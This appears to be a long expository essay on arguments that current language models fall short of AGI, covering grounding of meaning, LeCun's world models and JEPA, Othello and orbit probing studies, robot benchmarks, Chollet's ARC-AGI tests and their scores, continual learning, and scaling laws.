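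Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice in such emergencies. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and answered that because people constantly say new things, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A neural network doesn't have to memorise every reply, as a table of stored replies would.

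A defender can still say that the advice means nothing to the model and that A supplies the meaning by reading it. But then the model's lack of understanding makes no difference to the advice, and it is no obstacle to AGI under any definition based on what a system can do.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller excluded models whose training connects text to something else. They said that a model trained on text and separate, unlabelled photographs could not say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Today's leading models can answer such questions, but this doesn't refute the argument, because their training pairs pictures with words. Bender and Koller also conceded that a collection of computer programs gives partial grounding if it includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and the learner can interpret the tests. Since then, companies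 have trained models by having them run programs and receive the results. A critic of these models would have to argue that such connections to the world are too weak, which is a matter of degree.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Other researchers reject the assumption that meaning depends on contact with objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start with terms that have no object to refer to, such as "justice", or "perpetual motion machine", which describes something impossible. They argue that even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from stamps. A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use scents, but we would still recognise these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mostly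 in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of information about those relations.

Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Human concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the movements, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text. They cite some evidence that this happens. One group found that a model trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are similar. Another found that language models needed only a few examples to match their concepts to real ones.

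They accept that text doesn't supply everything. They agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but say it may know a good deal else about coconuts, just as people knew something about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O. In their version of the theory, grounding is one part of meaning, and it matters more for some words than for others. This seems right for "coconut", and it explains why models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better.

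Words can also refer to things that the speaker has never encountered. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because we belong to a community that uses the name for it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen have argued that language models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. The survey also mentions a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

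In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a machine whose writing can't be told apart from a person's from one that also matches a person's ability to see and handle things, with its words grounded in those abilities. The test he proposes is easier to settle because it turns much of the dispute about meaning into one about what machines can do in the physical world.

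### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's objection concerns prediction. He argues that people rarely write down how objects move, fall and break, because everyone learned it as a small child. To show how much a child takes in, he compares the training text of a large language model with the data that reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes:

```
text:   20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes                        =  60 terabytes
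child:  16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes   = 115 terabytes
```

The multiplication is correct. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to get through the text, yet by this count a child sees nearly twice as much data in four years. The exact ratio means little, because the estimate for the optic nerves is very rough. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun put it at 20 megabytes a second, ten times the figure used here. But the comparison still undermines the idea that the internet has so much text that it must contain nearly everything worth learning.

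A byte of vision and a byte of text are hard to compare, so byte counts don't show that the child learns more. Two megabytes of vision a second is about the data rate of a high-definition film, and most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next. A sentence saying that the Earth goes round the sun takes up about 30 bytes, and a person could look at the sky for a lifetime without working that out. LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition to find regularities. This is true, but it makes the number of bytes a poor measure of what there is to learn.

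Children who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for the comparison. They receive nothing through the optic nerves, and touch and hearing carry far less data than sight, but they learn to speak and to find their way around. Like sighted children, they learn by acting. A child who drops a spoon and hears it land has learned something about cause and effect that is hard to get from watching. The News International reports that LeCun says intelligence starts with action, not words, so it is odd that his best-known comparison counts only what passes through the eyes.

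Even if the comparison were sound, it would only support training on other kinds of data. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which adds up to a child's 16,000 hours in about half an hour, and the makers of language models can train on video too. LeCun still needs to argue that their methods can't make good use of video.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

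His further argument is that predicting every detail is a waste of effort. Suppose that a system watches a car approach a junction on a windy day and has to predict the next few seconds of video. Whether the car will turn is worth predicting. How each leaf on the trees will move is impossible to predict, but a system that has to produce every pixel must produce the leaves as well, and its training penalises it for getting them wrong. LeCun thinks that language models avoid this difficulty only because text has a limited set of tokens, for which a network can list the probabilities. (He also argues that errors build up as a model writes one token after another, but that is an objection to its reliability.)

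In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers, E(*x*). An encoder does the same for the later scene *y*. A second network, the predictor P, receives E(*x*) and, if the system is to plan, a proposed action *a*. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between P(E(*x*), *a*) and E(*y*). Because the error depends only on these lists of numbers, the encoder can omit details such as the leaves while still representing the car.

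If the encoder gives the same numbers for every scene, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Designers therefore have to add something to the training that keeps the representations different from each other. Once trained, the system can plan by running many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun calls this a world model.

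The best evidence for the approach comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In 2025 a team there trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The model picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts in laboratories that were not in the training data. That December, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined his new company published VL-JEPA, which combines vision and language. It had 1.6 billion weights. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it matched the best models with 2 billion on tests of visual understanding, but does not consider this a feat in itself. It is more impressive that VL-JEPA needed only about a third as many decoding operations.

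The company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product or a research result of its own. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it was starting with fundamental research and, unlike some start-ups, would not release a product in three months. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described new papers from LeCun's circle as support for what JEPA tries to learn, but also as evidence that current models remain brittle. In September, the company's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI is too young for this to count against LeCun's idea, but his claim that the architecture will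 overtake language models is still a forecast.

### A board inside the network

Language models might also learn world models without anyone designing them to. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study using the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares where the players had put their pieces. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its predicted next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions.

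Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity. It got only 1.7% of the squares wrong. When they altered this activity to match a board with one piece flipped, the first network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is strong evidence that the network, now known as Othello-GPT, had formed a representation of the board and was using it. The result refutes the blanket claim that a system trained to predict the next token can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. But Othello has just 64 squares, and the list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas text describes the physical world much less completely.

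In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks also use the board when they learn something new. They took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them a little further on small, artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen a game scored 0.71. The transformer trained on Othello was also worse at telling different positions apart.

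When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept the information required to predict the next move and lost some other information about the board. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network can represent the board well enough to play, and even use that representation while playing, without relying on it for a different task.

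### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network that could predict the positions of planets, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, would also arrive at something like Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. His law also applies to falling apples and to tides, which can't be predicted from Kepler's ellipses.

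Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

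The result shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. But *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure depended partly on how Vafa's team had set up the network. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than any other two, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

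Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When the model received 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. When it received only the last two, its activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly instead.

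Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew this. The limit steered the network strongly towards a particular kind of law without building in the law of gravity itself, which fits Marcus's view that learning systems need innate constraints. The network that was given more positions made more accurate predictions, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would have picked Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

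The experiments are also awkward for LeCun. His dislike of tokens for physical data looks justified, but JEPA also learns by prediction, and nothing in them suggests that predicting abstract representations would by itself lead to the right law. Neither network was a language model, however. Current language models have read Newton's law in many textbooks and can write a program that applies it, so the experiments bear more on whether AI systems will find new laws from raw data than on whether they can use known ones.

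### Robots in late 2026

In 2026 language models became surprisingly good at parts of robot control, which is evidence against the claim that training on text and images gives them no useful knowledge of the physical world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September, briefly led RoboDojo, a test of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, while older language models could usually only give high-level instructions to another system. Astra was still too slow for most practical work because it stopped for seconds at a time between movements.

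Astra's lead depended on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well when a task required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, and the best specialised models did better at that task. This is roughly what we would expect if a system learns a lot from text about what to do and much less about how to do it physically.

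Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found a similar pattern in November. It gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including credit for unfinished tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

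In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once.

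Anthropic has also found that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Some of the difficulty comes from the connection between the model and the robot. The company Robocurve gave GPT-6.2 Astra's robot arms new control software, which let the model adjust their speed and send several commands at once. The same model then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five out of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

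Companies can also train a model to produce the movements itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, released in November 2026, is a vision-language-action model, like those that failed the four-block Tower of Hanoi, and can control robots ranging from a pair of arms to a full humanoid. On production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid using it took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). In the laboratory, the model tied a bow on a gift box and moved liquid with a pipette.

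These results weaken the claim that systems descended from language models can't learn to act in the physical world, but they don't yet show a general ability to do so. The factory robot had some weeks of additional training, and Google DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said developers still have to choose between high accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. These limits don't count against AGI in Mollick's sense, but a machine that can't load a dishwasher is far from meeting OpenAI's definition.

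Predictions about which physical tasks will stay hard for robots have also proved unreliable. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that more video demonstrations had apparently been enough. A person produces these demonstrations by steering the robot through the task hundreds of times, which is far more practice than most people need.

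## The argument that current systems do not learn new things as people do

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had spent decades measuring skill when they should have measured how efficiently a system acquires it. A robot that can spread peanut butter after hundreds of demonstrations, for example, has a skill but did not acquire it efficiently. Chollet's criticism of current AI starts from this difference.

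A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could probably learn other difficult things too. Playing well doesn't show the same about a chess program, because its developers can write in knowledge of chess or let it play millions of practice games. Chollet wrote that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, and the skill is then poor evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

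### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to new cases. If two people who have never touched a piano each practise for ten hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition, at least with respect to the piano. If one of them had practised for a thousand hours, their playing alone would not show which was more intelligent.

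To make this exact, Chollet separated the learner from what it produces. The learner works through a task's training cases and produces a "skill program", which handles new cases without further help. Under his formula, the learner scores higher the harder it is to get from the training cases to the new ones, and lower the more it knew about the task at the start and the more it received in training. The formula averages this score over all the tasks in the chosen range. For general intelligence, Chollet chose the tasks that matter to people, and so rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale.

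In one of Chollet's examples, the algorithm that trains a network to play a game is the learner, and the trained network is only the skill program. A language model fits both descriptions, because its weights are as fixed as the trained network's, but it can also work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in its prompt. Chollet designed a test to measure this ability.

### A puzzle worked through

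The test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
             before      after
example 1    0 3 0       0 0 0
             0 0 0       0 0 0
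             0 0 0       0 3 0

example 2    5 0 0       0 0 0
             0 0 4       0 0 0
             0 0 0       5 0 4

test         0 6 0         ?
             0 2 0
             7 0 0
```

At least three rules fit the first example: turn the grid upside down, move each coloured cell down two rows, or let each cell fall to the bottom. The second example eliminates two of them, because turning the grid over would leave the 4 in the middle row, and moving the 4 down two rows would push it off the grid. So the cells fall. In the test grid, the 7 is already at the bottom, the 2 drops one row, and the 6 lands on top of it:

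```
0 0 0
0 6 0
7 2 0
```

Neither example showed two cells falling in the same column. People assume that the cells will stack, because they know that solid objects don't pass through each other. Chollet allowed the puzzles to depend on such knowledge, which some psychologists think is innate, and on simple ideas of number, geometry and goal-directed action. He excluded language and anything else that people have to be taught. He also argued that designers should build this core knowledge into AI systems, which is close to Marcus's case for innate constraints.

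Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that the real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and typically two to six examples. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next, so memorised answers do not help.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated, for example by requiring several steps in sequence. The average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, up from about 30 in the first version, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

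The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players have to find out what the keys do and what the goal is by trying things. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that someone solved each game, which is a lower bar than one typical person solving them all.

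The AI is scored on how many actions it takes to finish each level, compared with a fairly good human player. If the person took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. According to the podcaster Tim Scarfe, a program called StochasticGoose won a preview contest largely by brute force, but its approach did badly once the organisers began to score efficiency.

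In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. A player who finished the first level of every game as efficiently as a person, and then stopped, would score about 6.7%. The models were therefore either failing levels meant as tutorials or taking several times as many actions as a person to complete them.

### How the scores rose

Symbolic methods led at first. The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand. Similar programs dominated for the next three years, until neural networks overtook them in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored about 5%.

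| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| December 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
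| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

The contest entries ran offline under a tight limit on computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the commercial models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores for commercial models come from the foundation's standard harness, and some models score much higher with their companies' own settings.

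Chollet was right that larger networks alone would not be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the latest language models still did poorly on the first version in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning at length. But the models that later passed all three versions were language models with further training, and the sceptics had not expected this to work so quickly. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) predicted that the games would require new ideas, and described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as "well within the realm of science fiction". Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on nearly every level.

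The models' mistakes also changed. In the spring, GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played another game. By its fourth move it had discovered that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down the rules of each game in its own symbolic shorthand.

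### How the contest winners worked

In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the contest results that the foundation announced on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. Yi-Chia Chen came first with Fields Model, a system built on open-source AI. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each problem before answering.

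One form of this, test-time training, had also been central to the winning entries of 2024 and 2025. The program starts with a network already trained on many puzzles, often computer-generated ones. For each new puzzle, it makes variants of the examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours, then briefly trains the network on them. The network answers the test, and the program discards what the network learned before starting the next puzzle.

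*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026) tested this method by training a fresh set of added weights on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle's own examples, which improved the answers. When the examples had wrong outputs, the improvement disappeared and the network solved only 2% of the puzzles, so it must have learned something about the rule and not just the format. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an attempt to improve on the 2025 winner, extra practice on up to 97,113 other puzzles made almost no difference, while training on each new puzzle's examples raised the number solved from two to six out of 30 computer-generated puzzles. The sample is small, but the result fits Chollet's view that adapting to a new problem matters more than practising on old ones.

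Tufa Labs won the contest for games. Its entry for the June stage, the Duck, used an open model with 27 billion weights. According to ARC Prize (2026), the Duck's software stored the state of the game as variables in the programming language Python. The model wrote and ran short programs to examine that state, chose an action, and looked at the result. The software continually deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones. The team found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it improvised.

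### What a high score is evidence of

A high score is weaker evidence of efficient learning if the model has trained on similar problems. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. It had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. A company can also have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few private test puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, though it can't tell whether anyone intended it.

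The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but their format was public by the time Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games designed by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The result gives reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-3 scores measure learning in general. It is less useful for judging the models released since then.

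Small specialised networks raise a similar doubt about the puzzles. Cognizant trained a network with 75 million weights on ARC data alone. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, and it can't do anything else. CompressARC, a program from the 2025 contest, is more impressive by Chollet's standard. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

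Chollet's definition counts everything that a system learned beforehand, whereas the game score counts only actions after the game begins and ignores thinking time. Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and leading language models were trained on text about thousands of video games. People also bring a lifetime of experience, and many of them have played video games. A fair comparison would have to measure both kinds of experience, but the companies do not publish their training data and nobody knows how to measure a person's experience. The claim that language models learn less efficiently than people is therefore plausible over their whole training, but it no longer holds for learning the rules of a small game.

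Cost is easier to measure, and the foundation plots every score against it. In December 2025, the winning contest entry cost $0.20 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while the best result, from software that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers, cost about $30. AlexNot, the purely symbolic program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. GPT-6 Astra's run of 55 games under the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for a game that most people can finish in minutes. ARC Prize explains that the run cost more at lower reasoning settings because the model reasoned less before each move and needed more moves. These prices are high, but the price of a given ability has tended to fall quickly.

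### The moving goal

Each time AI systems have passed one version of the test, the foundation has released a harder one. Critics of the sceptics see this as moving the goalposts. In 2019, Chollet responded to the same complaint about chess. He argued that beating a chess champion had never been good evidence of a machine's intelligence, because the intelligence lay in its programmers.

That answer doesn't work as well for ARC, which he designed to measure intelligence itself. His better defence is a criterion he stated in December 2024, before the recent advances: AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. New versions of the test follow from this criterion, and *ARC-AGI-3* openly describes the remaining gap as a moving target. But searching for such tasks always focuses on what AI does worst. It can reveal that something is missing,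 but not how much that matters for anything people want done.

Chollet has also changed his view. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had set AGI back by years. In 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, he cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, on the grounds that AI could now adapt to some new problems.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require having new ideas, not just applying known ones. The organisers accept that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cite the 2026 proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. Such a test may be difficult to design without abandoning Chollet's criterion, since most people rarely have an idea that is new to the world. If the tasks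 only require ideas new to the player, it is unclear how they will differ from the games that models can already play.

### Learning on the job

An ARC game is over within hours, and the model retains nothing from it. Sutton's criticism concerns learning over months and years. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an intelligent agent acts, observes the consequences and changes what it does next time. A language model learns in training to predict what a person would write, which is different from predicting what will happen. Once people are using it, its weights don't change in response to the consequences of its answers. He also argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world by which the model could succeed or fail.

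Sutton thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee in a small firm soon learns which customer pays late and which machine jams in damp weather. No training set contains these facts, and they change.

Patel had reached a similar conclusion in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, after spending over a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. The models did passable work from the start but did not improve as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argued that no notes would be good enough to teach a student this way. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work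 on the job as easily as a person does.

He did not accept all of Sutton's case. After the interview, he argued that imitating human text gives a model the knowledge it needs before it can learn much from trial and error, so the two kinds of learning complement each other. This seems right. Companies already train models on the results of the models' own actions, such as whether a program the model wrote passes a test. The models learn from experience in that sense, but before release and on tasks the company has chosen.

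Continuing to train a model after release is difficult. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so an adjustment that reduces the error on a new case can increase it on an older one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Most workplaces also lack a reliable test for deciding which answers to reward, and a company with millions of users can't put what it learns from one of them into a model that serves all the others.

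### Notes, long contexts and new weights

The simplest reply to Sutton and Patel is to let the model write things down. Many agents now keep notes and read them at the start of the next task. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), agents search a record of an earlier agent's actions for specific terms before continuing that agent's work. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC contest with a similar idea, in which the model uses code to search a complete history of what it has seen and done.

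Notes work well for facts, like the one about the late-paying customer. They also avoid catastrophic forgetting, since adding a sentence leaves the others unchanged. They work less well for judgement that people find hard to put into words, which was the point of Patel's saxophone analogy. But the analogy understates how much a model's training helps it use the notes. A student who already played every other wind instrument could learn a lot from written advice about the saxophone, and the ARC games show that current models can use what they have recorded on one level to do better on the next.

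A long context lets a model keep the original material as well as a summary of it. Several models can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words of English. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much, a little more than a working week. That is enough for most projects but far too little for a career. Beyond that limit, the software has to summarise or delete material, as the Duck did.

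The third reply is to train weights after all, but only a small number of them. Test-time training often uses an adapter, a small set of added weights that the software trains while the original ones stay fixed. A network layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 16.8 million of them. Instead of learning a separate adjustment for each one, an adapter can learn two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to produce a full grid of adjustments. That takes only 65,536 new weights, about 0.4% as many, so a company could keep a separate adapter for each customer.

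The ARC results show that an adapter can learn a simple rule from a handful of examples in minutes. They do not show lasting learning, because the program discards the adapter after each puzzle. If it kept them all, it would need a way to choose the right ones for a new problem. Merging them into the main network would risk forgetting again. Researchers have only recently begun to build tests for learning over longer periods. *Continual Learning Bench* appeared in June 2026, and *Continual-ARC*, which tests how systems acquire skills over a working lifetime, followed that November.

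How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize's definition includes skills that take people years of practice, so a model that can't accumulate experience does not meet it, however well it plays new games. A model that already knows most of a profession could meet Mollick's narrower definition with good notes and a long context, unless the job depends too heavily on knowledge that can only be gained by working there.

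## The argument that progress is slower and less reliable than it looks

Even if nothing in principle stops language models from reasoning, acting and learning as people do, AGI could still be a long way off. Some sceptics argue that making models bigger brings diminishing gains, and that even models that usually succeed fail too often to work unsupervised. They also think test scores exaggerate how much of a real job a model can do. Most of the evidence concerns work on a computer, so it applies mainly to AGI in Mollick's narrow sense.

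### Diminishing returns

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text, known as its loss (*L*), falls steadily as developers use more computing power (*C*) to train it, roughly as *L* ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Diminishing returns were therefore part of the theory from the start. Supporters of scaling were betting that small reductions in loss would keep bringing large new abilities.

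Marcus argued in a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and LeCun, then at Meta, mocked him.

By 2025 he felt vindicated. Elon Musk's Grok 3 still made elementary mistakes after training with 15 times as much computing as Grok 2. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many users. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 then used less computing than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The article attributes this partly to a chip shortage, since continuing the earlier trend would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's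 processors for three months.

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. But companies had already begun to change that approach. Infobae reports that Marcus himself now says nobody merely enlarges language models any more. A respondent could therefore have doubted scaling and still expected AGI within a few years by other means.

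Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 largely support Marcus's account of pretraining in that period. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these numbers:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
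| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. The main reason is reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Marcus was right that loss is a poor guide to ability, but abilities improved quickly while pretraining barely advanced. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training had not focused on.

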